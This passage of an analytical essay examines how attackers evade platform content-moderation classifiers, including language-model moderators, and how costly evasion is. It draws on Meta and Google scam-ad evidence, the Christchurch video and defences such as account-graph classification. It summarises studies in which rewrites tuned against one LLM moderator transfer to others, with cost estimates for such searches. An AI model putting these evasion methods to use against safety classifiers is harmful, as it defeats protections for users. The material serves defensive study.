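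The tests also leave out most of the defenses that surround a classifier, including account checks, user reports of posts that got through, and retraining on attacks the platform has noticed. A rewritten post counts as a success as soon as it passes the classifier, even if a real platform might have removed it an hour later. These omissions make the tests considerably overstate the danger from bulk campaigns. They matter less for a threat or an intimate picture, which may do its harm within minutes.

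Other assumptions make the danger look smaller than it is. When researchers alter every item once, they report an average over successes and failures, but a real attacker reposts only the successes. An attacker with ten accounts, or ten days, can also get around a cap of 50 queries per item. Przybyła and colleagues point out that an attacker could learn from earlier attacks on the same classifier and so need fewer queries for each new text.

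Attackers can also practise on a model other than the one they want to evade. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers prepared attacks on hate-speech detectors by altering text until a stand-in model classified it as acceptable. Jian and colleagues tested how well such attacks transfer by taking rewrites developed against one of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and trying them unchanged on the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded. That is well below the attack's success rate with direct feedback, but well above the 32% to 37% of original posts that these models missed. An attacker who had practised this way would start on a real platform with a success rate of about half, without having lost any accounts.

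I think the feedback and the absence of account losses distort the results most for spam and fraud, where the attacker has to make money. For a person who needs only one success and has time to practise, the one-shot results are more misleading.

A robustness target would require measuring an attacker's full cost, including accounts, labour and computing, but none of the tests does this. A rough calculation from Jian and colleagues' design suggests that finding an evasion method might be cheap. A group contains about 22 posts on average, so twelve rounds would take about 260 submissions. If the platform caught every submission and closed an account for each, the attacker would lose $26 at the ten-cent account price used earlier. The search would take longer without the written reasons, but even a hundred times as many submissions would cost only $2,600 in accounts.

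Whether the method is profitable depends partly on what the platform does when it catches a post. Suppose that 80% of the rewrites succeed, that the platform catches the other 20% and closes an account for each, and that sending a post costs 0.01 cents. The attacker then has to earn about 2.5 cents per successful post to break even. That is 25 times what the spammer in the earlier example earned, so that spammer would lose money. If the platform only deletes the posts and leaves the accounts open, the attacker breaks even at 0.0125 cents per successful post.

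The AutoMod audit gives some idea of how often a platform closes accounts in practice. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' chatbots, so they had to create 30 developer accounts to send about 300,000 messages, or one account for every 10,000 messages. At ten cents per account, that adds a thousandth of a cent to the cost of a message. Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch's protections against fraudulent activity caused the bans, in which case the hateful content may have had little to do with them. On a public stream, a human moderator would probably have banned the accounts much sooner.

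## What gets past moderation on live platforms?

Researchers who test a classifier know which items break the rules because they chose them, but a platform doesn't know which posts in its own feed do. It can count the posts it removed, but its records don't distinguish a scam that evaded the classifier from an honest post. These failures become known only when someone checks a random sample, audits the platform from outside or leaks its internal documents.

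### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a platform's content, or of the content people view there, that breaks the rules. To estimate it, the platform draws a random sample and has people label every item, including those that no software flagged and no user reported. Facebook samples views rather than posts, so a scam that a million people see counts for far more than one that ten people see.

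Estimating how often rare violations occur requires a large sample. If reviewers find 5 violating views among 10,000, the estimate is 0.05%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%. With 50 among 100,000, the range narrows to about 0.04% to 0.07%. Reviewers can also miss violations. If a coded post fools them as well as the classifier, they record it as permitted, so the estimate is too low for the kind of content that evaders produce.

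Prevalence can be low because few people break the rules, even if the classifier works poorly. To calculate recall, a platform has to count both the violations it removed and the ones still up. The proactive rate covers only removed content, so it doesn't show how many violations the platform missed.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed before any report | 855,000 | 95,000 |
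| Removed after a report | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Never removed | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of violations removed | 90% | 10% |

Platform B's proactive rate could even rise while its moderation got worse. If its staff ignored every user report, the 5,000 posts in the third row would stay up and the rate would reach 100%.

Facebook may have resembled Platform B. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in which staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on Facebook. The company's public reports that year gave a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech and a prevalence of around 0.05% of views. All three figures can be true together. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, replied that prevalence was the figure to focus on, because the company also shows doubtful posts to fewer people without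 removing them. That is a fair answer about what an average user sees, but it doesn't refute the estimate of 3 to 5%.

### Deceptive ads that passed Google's checks

Outsiders can audit ads more easily than ordinary posts because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public ad archive. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University searched Google's archive for deceptive software ads (*AdLens*, 2026). They collected 188,834 ads for software, mobile apps and electronics that had run in the European Economic Area. Removing exact text duplicates left 112,761, according to Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*.

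A lightweight program first ranked the ads by how closely they resembled known deceptive ones. Two language models then judged the suspicious ads independently, and a third settled their disagreements. All of these models were openly available, and most came from Google itself. The judging took less than 12 hours on a graphics processor rented at $1.57 an hour, and a server cost another $96, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. So the computing cost at most about $115.

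| Kind of ad | Ads found | Times shown in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| False warning of a virus or other threat | 238 | over 16 million |
| False or unrealistic promise | 3,346 | 89.9 million |
| Hides the advertiser or the purpose | 258 | at least 1.6 million |

One Polish ad told people that their phone had picked up 178 viruses on adult websites, and Google showed it about 1.1 million times. Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026) points out that this is not the number of victims, since most people who see such an ad don't click on it, let alone pay.

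The 3,842 ads make up 3.4% of those left after the researchers removed duplicates. This share doesn't measure how common deception is in Google's advertising, because the researchers chose a field known for it and counted each ad once, however often Google showed it. They may also have missed many deceptive ads, because the first step favours ads that resemble known tricks, and the system works poorly on ads with little text and can't read Cyrillic or Arabic script.

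The count could also be too high. Analysts checked some samples by hand, but neither Help Net Security nor Antipov gives an error rate for the language models' verdicts. Errors on a few popular ads would affect the number of showings most. A single ad that ran for over two years accounts for 14.5 million of the 89.9 million showings in the second row, so if the verdict on that ad is wrong, the correct total is 16% lower.

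Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* reports that the company's systems caught over 99% of rule-breaking ads in 2025 before anyone saw them. Antipov reports that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year. If the 99% refers to those 8.3 billion, up to 83 million ads ran before Google stopped them, and ads that it never stopped aren't counted. The study therefore doesn't refute Google's claim, and a few thousand ads would hardly change a percentage of billions anyway.

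The researchers also tested the ordinary reporting button by reporting more than 20 suspicious ads of ten different types. Google decided that most of them broke no rule, and some that it agreed were violations were still visible a week later. In one case Google said it couldn't review an ad that anyone could see in its archive. The researchers also found 42 ads leading to a web domain tied to TamperedChef, a campaign that spreads data-stealing software through fake PDF programs. They reported one, which Google took down, but the other 41 kept running.

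Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that they had tried hard to reach Google's trust and safety team but got no answer. The closest thing to a reply is Google's general position, reported in *Klikasz na własne ryzyko. Sztuczna inteligencja ujawnia skalę oszustw w Google Ads* (Tokarz, 2026), that reporting an ad sends it to the moderation team but doesn't immediately block the whole campaign.

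Easy evasion doesn't explain most of the false warnings well. An ad that reads "Your phone has been severely damaged by 33 types of viruses" isn't disguised, and models that Google gives away can recognise it. Either Google's checks scored such ads too low to trigger action, or its rules allow more than the researchers think they should. Google rejected most of the reports, which suggests the rules are the reason, though there were only 20-odd reports. It's also easier to find three kinds of deception in an archive than to judge every ad before it runs. A fair number of false alarms is acceptable in an audit because people can check the results afterwards, but a live filter with the same error rate might block thousands of honest advertisers.

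The 41 surviving ads are a clearer case. Google had accepted that the first ad deserved removal but failed to connect it to the others, which led to the same domain. The weakness was in checking who was behind the ads, rather than in checking their wording. As a result, a successful report removed only one of the advertiser's 42 ads. Blocking the domain would have disrupted the advertiser more, but perhaps not for long, as Roongta says these advertisers often switch domains.

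Some of the 258 ads that hide their purpose look like evasion. One French ad, shown 1.6 million times, had nothing on it to identify the maker or the product. A classifier that reads only the ad has almost no evidence of such an ad's purpose.

Meta has faced a related tactic, ads that covertly point to illegal material, and in October 2026 it presented a model to detect them. Such an ad only needs to provide a route to the material, and everything else in it can be innocent. The most likely reason these ads get through is that moderation is easy to evade this way, since the advertiser gives up very little by leaving the incriminating part out of the ad. The new model is good evidence that Meta thought its earlier checks were missing these ads. Outsiders can't tell from this how many got through, or how well the model will work once advertisers have learned what it detects.

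### What Meta knew about its scam ads

A public archive shows which ads got through but not how the platform's software assessed them. Leaked documents fill part of that gap for Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the agency's investigations from November and December 2025, which drew on several years of Meta's internal documents.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The estimate covers illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Meta's staff also estimated that its platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year. Meta had roughly 3.48 billion daily users in mid-2025, according to the security company Gen Digital, so the average user would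 have seen about four of these ads a day.

The $7 billion divided by a year of such showings comes to about $1.28 per thousand, or an eighth of a cent each. That is thirteen times the sending cost in the invented spam example, and the advertisers kept paying it, presumably because each showing earned them more than that on average. A filter that makes bulk posting only slightly more expensive won't deter people who earn that much per showing.

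Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but declined to give the new figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams, or because people stopped reporting when nothing happened. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports users filed each week about fraudsters messaging them.

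Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's software had already flagged. Reuters reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when the software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suppose the software accurately gives each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent. Banning all of them would remove about 800 fraudsters and 200 honest businesses. With a 95% threshold, all 1,000 stay. Meta has good reason to be cautious, since a small shop that loses its advertising may lose most of its customers, but the threshold also lets about 800 fraudsters stay without having to evade the software.

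Meta charged these suspected scammers more. It sells ads by auction, and under a policy of "penalty bids" a likely scammer below the threshold had to bid more money to win. This makes each showing more expensive, so some scams should become unprofitable. Meta also earned more from each scam ad it did sell, which made up for part of the lost sales. Stone said that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. That suggests the policy reduced scams somewhat and that Meta didn't make money from it overall.

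Advertisers who were caught could also often keep advertising. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. In the earlier spam example, closing accounts after eight catches instead of one would raise the catch rate needed to make spam unprofitable from 0.9% to 6.7%. Closing them after 500 would raise it to 75%. Real advertising accounts cost and earn quite different amounts, but a platform that allows more catches before closing an account would still need a much better classifier.

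A strict cap on lost revenue would also limit what any classifier could achieve. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support him, because the company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be difficult under such a small, rigid cap. But the manager in charge told the team to be cautious and referred to "specific revenue guardrails".

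### Failing to detect and choosing not to act

A scam ad can run because the platform's classifier missed it and gave it a low score, or because the platform chose not to act on a high score. Users can't tell which happened, but a better classifier helps only in the first case.

Reuters found evidence of both at Meta, and of scams that the rules didn't cover. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, its staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off a designer brand and promotions for fake concert tickets. A classifier that enforced those policies correctly would have passed about 112 of the 146. Detection failures are also likely, since Meta's staff complained in 2022 about a lack of investment in automated scam detection.

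The best evidence that platforms choose how much banned advertising to let through comes from China, where companies may advertise on Meta's platforms to people abroad. Meta's sales there exceeded $18 billion in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team with stronger enforcement tools cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

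Meta could evidently stop around half of these ads when it tried. Reuters reported that the team was asked to pause its work after Zuckerberg became involved. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told those working on scams to redouble their efforts everywhere. Whatever the reason, enforcement weakened and the ads returned. Part of the rebound came from new agencies, so weaker checks on who could join probably contributed, along with looser enforcement against existing agencies. Other things may have changed in those months, but a rise from 9% to 16% so soon after the team closed is hard to attribute to better disguises.

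For Meta's paid ads, lenient thresholds and penalties best explain the fraud that gets through, followed by gaps in the rules. It is fairly certain that Meta knowingly let suspected fraudsters advertise, because the penalty bids make no sense otherwise, and Stone defended them as a way to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. The size of the effect is far less certain, because "much of the fraud" gives no percentage and nobody outside the company can say how many of the 15 billion daily showings would disappear if the threshold were 80%.

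A lenient threshold also makes evasion easier, so the two explanations overlap. In the five-word spam filter described earlier, the spammer's lowest-cost disguise had a cost of 4. If the filter's limit rises from 4 points to 7, adding one harmless word at a cost of 1 is enough. Similarly, an advertiser whom Meta's software rates at 96% needs only a small change to get below the threshold. Leaked documents that show many advertisers just below the threshold could therefore reflect either Meta's leniency or the advertisers' skill at staying there.

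### Scams that need no advertising

Most scam attempts on Meta's platforms are "organic" (unpaid) content rather than ads, such as false listings on Facebook Marketplace and fake dating profiles. The company estimated in December 2024 that users saw 22 billion of these a day. They cost nothing to publish, so scammers' main expense is accounts.

In 2022 Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers in war zones and sent millions of messages a week to lure people into romance frauds. Even five million messages a week would average at most 50 per account, or about seven a day, which is fewer than many real people send. A limit on how fast each account can send messages would therefore have barely affected the operation, and each message could have been ordinary. Weak account checks explain this case better than the messages' wording does, although Meta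 did eventually find the network.

The 2026 spam network on Threads, Meta's text-based social platform, is harder to judge. By July, Threads was full of fake promotions in the name of MrBeast, a YouTube star known for giving away money. Bell (2026), in *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam*, connected them to a large cryptocurrency fraud. An operation like this depends on bulk reposting because hardly anyone who sees a given post will fall for it.

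Gilmer and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage once a fixed method is in wide use. That should apply here, because ordinary users could see the pattern and the platform could have collected as many examples as it liked. Since the scam persisted anyway, disguise alone probably doesn't explain it. The best guess seems to be that the scammers could easily replace their accounts. But users would have seen much the same feed if Meta had recognised the posts and removed them a day late, or had set its threshold too high to catch them. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how long each account survived and how many of its posts Meta had already scored as suspicious.

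Some scams get past moderation because they come from real accounts that have been hacked. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. One former colleague lost C$40,000, about $28,000, because he thought he was dealing with someone he trusted. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline, and the recruiter estimates that Meta had received more than 100 reports by then. Account checks should have caught the takeover, and failing that, the reports should have. The text of the posts was probably the least useful evidence, since many people sincerely boast about their investments.

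### The Christchurch video

An older case is much closer to the evasion that researchers test. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to the company, fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and about 4,000 saw the video before Facebook removed it. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook's software also failed to flag the broadcast, although no evasion was involved, because the company said it had too few examples of such footage to train on.

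In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Up to 300,000 appeared on the site before the company took them down. The total excludes copies that Facebook never found, so the 80% blocked at upload is not a measure of recall. A proactive rate has the same limitation.

Differences between copies made the video of the 2019 New Zealand terrorist attack hard to match, although hash-matching should work best on a known video that nobody is allowed to post. Facebook reported more than 800 visually distinct versions in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). Some people worked together to upload versions edited to get past its systems. Others made matching harder unintentionally, for example by filming a screen with their phone and sending the result to a friend. Facebook began matching the soundtrack as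 well, since the sound often survives when somebody changes the picture.

The copies that got through most likely did so because the video was easy to alter. Facebook had identified it and was under enormous public pressure to remove it, so a deliberately lenient policy is very unlikely. Stricter account checks would have helped only a little, because many of the uploads came from ordinary people with ordinary accounts. The figures don't show how many of the 800 versions were deliberate evasion. That made no difference to the families of the dead, but it matters to a platform, because closing accounts can discourage a determined uploader but not someone who films a television without realizing that this evades detection.

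## What makes evasion more expensive?

Some defences make disguises less effective, so an attacker has to distort a message further or search longer for a method that works. Others make it more expensive to test disguises or replace lost accounts.

### Cleaning up text and images

Many disguises change how a word is written without making it much harder to read. A platform can run a program that reverses the common ones before the text reaches the classifier, for example by replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets. The attacker then has to use disguises that the program can't undo, and many of those are also harder to read.

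*Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, tested such a program on 520 prompts altered in six ways. The alterations changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions, but only 3.0% when the program cleaned the text first. The F1 score fell from 0.496 on the original prompts to 0.405 on the altered ones, and cleaning recovered about three-quarters of the loss. But a classifier with an F1 score below 0.5 makes many mistakes even on unaltered prompts. The researchers also generated the alterations themselves, and they note that their result doesn't cover an adaptive attacker.

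A model can also learn to restore disguised text, as Kurita and colleagues' second model did. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) provides pairs of plain and disguised Korean sentences for testing this. A learned model may handle variations that no rule covers, but it can also produce the wrong word.

Pictures are harder to clean up because a program can straighten or resize one, but if part of it is covered, the program has no original to restore it from. Alecci and colleagues found that many of the verdicts of OpenAI's moderation service changed after only mild or moderate alterations, so attackers still have easy ways to evade it, whatever clean-up it does.

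Clean-up also does nothing against a message rewritten in ordinary, correctly spelled words. Language models have made such rewriting easy, so clean-up probably hinders attackers less than it did a few years ago.

### Training on altered examples

A platform can add altered posts to the classifier's training data, so that an attacker who relies on a known alteration has to find another. How much extra work this creates for the attacker depends on how different the new alteration has to be.

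In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested image models on 22 kinds of alteration, similar to ones attackers had used against Google's image classifiers. They trained models on 19 kinds and held back three. The pictures showed ordinary things such as dogs and birds, and people could still recognise nearly all of them after alteration.

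Even small models did well on the 19 kinds of picture alteration they were trained on, but this training helped only a little with the three kinds held back. One model trained on all 19 did worse on those three than larger, newer models that had not been trained on any altered pictures. Adding another kind to the training data raised accuracy sharply when it resembled one of the three, but otherwise made little difference.

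This training can make a known evasion method useless without making the next one much harder to find. If a spammer paid $2,000 for a disguise that stops working, they may be able to buy another for the same price.

How much training hinders evasion depends heavily on the examples used. In Jian and colleagues' EvoHarmBench tests, safety training on ordinary moderation examples barely reduced successful evasion. Stimberg and colleagues found that training a model to resist invisible changes to pictures made it worse at handling visible ones, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about research on invisible changes. Training on the visible changes slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas similar training in 2019 made BERT worse at ordinary text.

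### Combining unlike classifiers

Suppose two classifiers each miss 30% of altered posts, and the platform stops any post that either one flags. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of altered posts get through. If they miss the same posts, 30% still get through, and the second classifier only adds false alarms.

Combining two models helped Kurita and colleagues for this reason, and image models can also make different mistakes from one another. In Stimberg and colleagues' hardest test, the best model did worse than another design on 8 of the 22 kinds of alteration, in some cases by eight percentage points or more. They didn't test the two together, so it's a guess that combining them would help.

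Leading language models from different companies seem to have many of the same weaknesses. About half of the rewrites that Jian and colleagues developed against one model also worked on another company's, so a second language model may stop only about half of what gets past the first.

Checking different kinds of evidence should make evasion harder. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook matched the video's soundtrack as well as its pictures, so an uploader had to alter both. Each further change takes more work and may spoil more of what the uploader wanted people to see or hear.

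### Telling the attacker less

An attacker who doesn't know which attempts failed has to make more of them. A platform can hide its scores, limit the number of attempts, or wait before acting.

In 2017, Instagram tried delaying enforcement against services that sold followers and likes by operating their customers' accounts. For some accounts, it blocked follows above a daily limit, and the services noticed at once and dropped to just under the limit. For others, it let the extra follows through and removed them a day later. Those services carried on as before, even during a week when Instagram did this to 90% of their customers' accounts. Both measures eliminated the extra follows, but blocking also let the services find the limit. As Instagram went on blocking likes over the following months, the services moved that activity to parts of the internet that the block didn't cover.

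Delaying removal works well against fake follows because they are worth little if they last only a day. It works less well against scams and threats, because by then a scam post may have collected most of its money and the target of a threat will have read it. Attackers can also rely less on feedback by practising on a similar classifier of their own, or use a second account to check whether a post is visible.

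Limiting the number of attempts can be very effective against a single account, as Przybyła and colleagues' tests with a cap of 50 queries suggest. But an attacker can get more attempts by using more accounts, so the limit raises the cost of evasion by roughly what those accounts cost.

### Varying the threshold at random

Even with very little feedback, an attacker can eventually find a fixed threshold and stay just below it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) works out how a defender should respond. In its model, the attacker chooses a behaviour *v* and earns *R*(*v*), even if caught. An attacker who is caught also loses *c*, such as the value of a lost account. The defender loses the attacker's net gain, plus a penalty for each false alarm.

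Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 20 honest accounts for each attacker's account. Each false alarm costs the platform $1, and getting caught costs the attacker $4.

| Activity | Share of honest accounts | Attacker's income | Chance of a flag under random thresholds | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | $1 | 0% | $1 |
| Medium | 6% | $2 | 25% | $1 |
| High | 3% | $3 | 50% | $1 |
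| Very high | 1% | $4 | 75% | $1 |

If the platform always flags high and very high activity, an attacker who knows this stays at medium and earns $2 without risk. The platform loses that $2, plus 80 cents for false alarms on 4% of the 20 honest accounts, for a total of $2.80. Every other fixed threshold costs it more.

If the platform instead chooses at random for each account, with equal probability, whether to flag medium activity and above, high and above, only very high, or nothing, the attacker expects to make $1 at every activity level. Staying just below a threshold therefore no longer helps. False alarms fall slightly, to 3.75% of honest accounts, and the platform's total loss is $1.75.

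In general, the platform should use each threshold in the middle of the range with probability

(*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / *c*,

which is the extra income from moving up one level, divided by the cost of getting caught. Here that is $1 / $4, or 25%. The attacker's best strategy is also random. Half of their accounts stay at low activity, and the rest divide among the three higher levels in the same 6:3:1 proportions as honest accounts. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy alone, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' filter and spammer never settled down.

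The result has limited use because its thresholds apply to how much a behaviour would earn an attacker, which a platform may not know, rather than to a classifier's ordinary score. Dritsoula and colleagues also say their model doesn't fit spam that a filter stops before anyone sees it, because that spam earns nothing.

Random thresholds can even help an attacker who loses nothing when caught. A post with a 25% chance of passing on each try has about a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. A platform can prevent this by keeping the same threshold for repeated versions of a post, provided it recognises them.

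### Retraining quickly

Retraining shortens the time an evasion method works. The spammer in the earlier example had to send 5.1 million posts to recover the $2,000 spent finding a disguise. At a million posts a day, the spammer makes a profit of $765 if the platform takes a week to make the disguise useless, but loses $420 if it takes only four days.

*ContiGuard* (2026) tests a toxicity detector that has to keep learning as new disguises appear. The test covers nine kinds of disguise, with 2,584 training examples of each, and a separate collection of disguised comments that people had actually written. A spammer who posts a million times a day produces 2,584 examples in under four minutes. Noticing that the posts belong together and confirming that they break the rules takes longer.

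Attackers can respond to retraining by posting faster at the start or by keeping several methods in reserve. They can also return to old disguises, since a model trained only on the newest ones may get worse at catching the old ones. Some attackers adapt faster than any realistic retraining schedule. Facebook has reported cases of attackers adapting to a new detection system within hours.

### Judging an account by its connections

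Evasion is harder when a classifier relies on evidence that attackers can't easily change. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system (DEC) that uses such evidence to look for abusive accounts that have got past the company's other checks.

An attacker decides how many friend requests a fake account sends, and will send fewer if Facebook acts against accounts that send too many. But the account's friends decide how many they send. DEC therefore leaves out an account's own properties and uses those of the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to it, and of whatever is connected to them. It calculates more than 20,000 figures for each account, such as the average age of its friends' accounts.

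These figures are hard for an attacker to change. Suppose a fake account has 50 friends whose accounts are one year old on average. If the attacker persuades someone with a 15-year-old account to become a friend, the average rises by only about three months, and the new friend also changes thousands of other figures in ways the attacker can't see.

The attacker could try to befriend many real people, but most would probably refuse, and Facebook's other systems look for accounts with many refused requests. The attacker could instead create a large group of fake accounts that befriend each other. A group with no outside friends is suspicious in itself, and if it has outside friends, the calculations include information about real people. Xu and colleagues add that the attacker doesn't know what a comparable group of real users looks like. These are convincing reasons to expect evasion to be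 difficult, but they are inferred from the design, not from a trial attack.

Training DEC requires many labelled accounts, but reliable labels are scarce because a reviewer has to consider hundreds of signals for each account. Facebook solved this by training in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns from about 32 million accounts that user reports, simple rules or the marks of known attacks had identified as fake, hacked, spamming or scamming, along with 260 million presumed honest. Reviewers who checked samples of these labels found 90–95% of them correct. The network learns to recognise all four kinds of abuse at once, reducing the 20,000 figures to 32 numbers that capture the most useful patterns.

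In the second stage, a small set of decision trees learns to classify accounts as abusive or not from those 32 numbers. It trains on 240,000 human-labelled accounts, half of them abusive. That is enough examples to learn from 32 numbers, though far too few to learn from 20,000 figures directly.

On accounts that had already passed earlier checks, the two stages together caught 50% of the abusive ones at 95% precision. A neural network trained only on the cheap labels caught 22%. A conventional classifier that used each account's own behaviour never reached 95% precision at all. (On a random sample that included accounts other systems had already caught, DEC's recall at the same precision was 98%, so most abusive accounts are much easier to recognise than the ones it was built for.)

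Facebook then monitored DEC on the live site for a month, and its precision never fell below 0.97. Reviewers also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users a day and found that an average of 3.8% of accounts were abusive. Counting the accounts DEC had removed, Facebook estimated that 5.2% would have been abusive without it, so DEC reduced the number of abusive accounts by about 27%. The share of abusive accounts that DEC caught held steady through the month, and Facebook had received no reports of attackers adapting to it since its launch.

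That is better evidence than most defences have, but it all comes from Facebook's own staff and data. The 5.2% assumes that every account DEC removed would otherwise have stayed up. DEC's real contribution would be smaller if other systems would have caught some of those accounts later, and larger if DEC also discouraged people from creating fake accounts. Reviewers may also have mistaken the most convincing fakes for real people, and those are the accounts that a successful evader would have.

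DEC's performance may have held steady for the month because attackers found it too expensive to evade, or because they had finished adapting before the measurements began. Xu and colleagues describe how attackers and defenders adjust to each other until they reach an equilibrium. The lack of reported adaptation since launch is more reassuring because it covers a longer period, but Facebook can report only the adaptation it notices.

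Fake accounts have also stayed cheap. In 2024–2025 they cost about eight cents on Meta's platforms, going by the Cambridge index's average price for a verification code. DEC may shorten the life of an account without changing the price of opening one, so the low price doesn't prove that DEC failed. It does suggest that DEC protects some things better than others. A new account with few connections gives DEC little data to classify it by. Xu and colleagues reply that such accounts do less harm. That is probably true of romance fraud, where the scammer has to seem like a real person with real friends, but it is less true of scam ads, because an advertiser pays to reach strangers and doesn't need friends.

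### Do platforms measure what attackers pay?

Meta's recent announcements about scams give numbers of accounts. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reports one such total. At eight cents each, replacing 3.7 million accounts would cost scammers about $300,000. It would cost far more if many were old accounts with real friends, but the total doesn't show how many were. *Scam sites stay active for years even after being blocked* (Saiyasombut, 2026) reports that another crackdown, with police in Thailand and elsewhere, removed 150,000 accounts. As that title suggests, a scammer who loses an account may still have a working website to send people to.

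More useful figures would be the price of replacement accounts before and after a new defence, and the time attackers need to find a method that passes. In 2014, researchers measured the price of Google accounts by buying them from merchants. A small trial on the platform can't replace these measurements. Xu and colleagues explain that attackers have no reason to change their methods while a defence affects only a few of their accounts, so the defence looks good in the trial and gets worse after launch.

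According to the Reuters reports reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade in April 2025. They concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google, but didn't explain why.

One likely reason is that Google checks the identity of most advertisers. On Meta, most advertisers needed only an ordinary user account, and a banned advertiser could return with a new one. According to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2025), when Taiwan and Singapore made Meta verify all advertisers, scam ads there fell immediately by as much as 29% in Meta's own tests. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in ads for investment scams, but it had also introduced its own scanning software, a public reporting site and fines, so the fall can't be attributed to verification alone.

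Meta's tests also showed that many scammers had chosen several countries for the same ad. When Meta couldn't show the ad in Taiwan, its software showed it more often in the others, so the scammers didn't have to adapt. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly move the harm to other countries unless the company enforced it worldwide. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the EU's preliminary findings against Meta in December 2026 called for better advertiser verification. If Meta verifies advertisers only for its European audience, the same software could show the blocked ads more often to everyone else.

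## What does extra robustness cost users and platforms?

A classifier that catches more disguised posts usually flags more innocent ones too, because ordinary users also misspell words, crop pictures and use slang. On a large platform, even a small rise in the false positive rate affects many people.

### Most posts are innocent

Suppose people publish 1 billion posts a day and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, break the rules. A classifier with a recall of 0.9 catches 900,000 of these. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5 million of the 999 million permitted posts, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

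| False positive rate | Permitted posts flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,995,000 | 15% |
| 0.25% | 2,497,500 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 99,900 | 90% |

Halving the false positive rate prevents 2.5 million wrong flags a day but still leaves nearly three wrong flags for every right one. At the original false positive rate, raising recall from 0.9 to 0.95 only increases the share of correct flags from 15.3% to 16.0%.

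Suppose 50,000 of the violating posts are disguised, and the platform hardens its classifier so that recall on them rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The classifier then catches 25,000 more violating posts a day. If hardening also raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the classifier wrongly flags another million posts a day, or 40 for each additional violating post it catches.

Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. The classifier in the table's first row judges about 99.5% of posts correctly, while a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported under EU rules for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. YouTube reported 0.15% recall for users' content and 99.96% for ads, so it is doubtful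 that the two figures measure the same thing.

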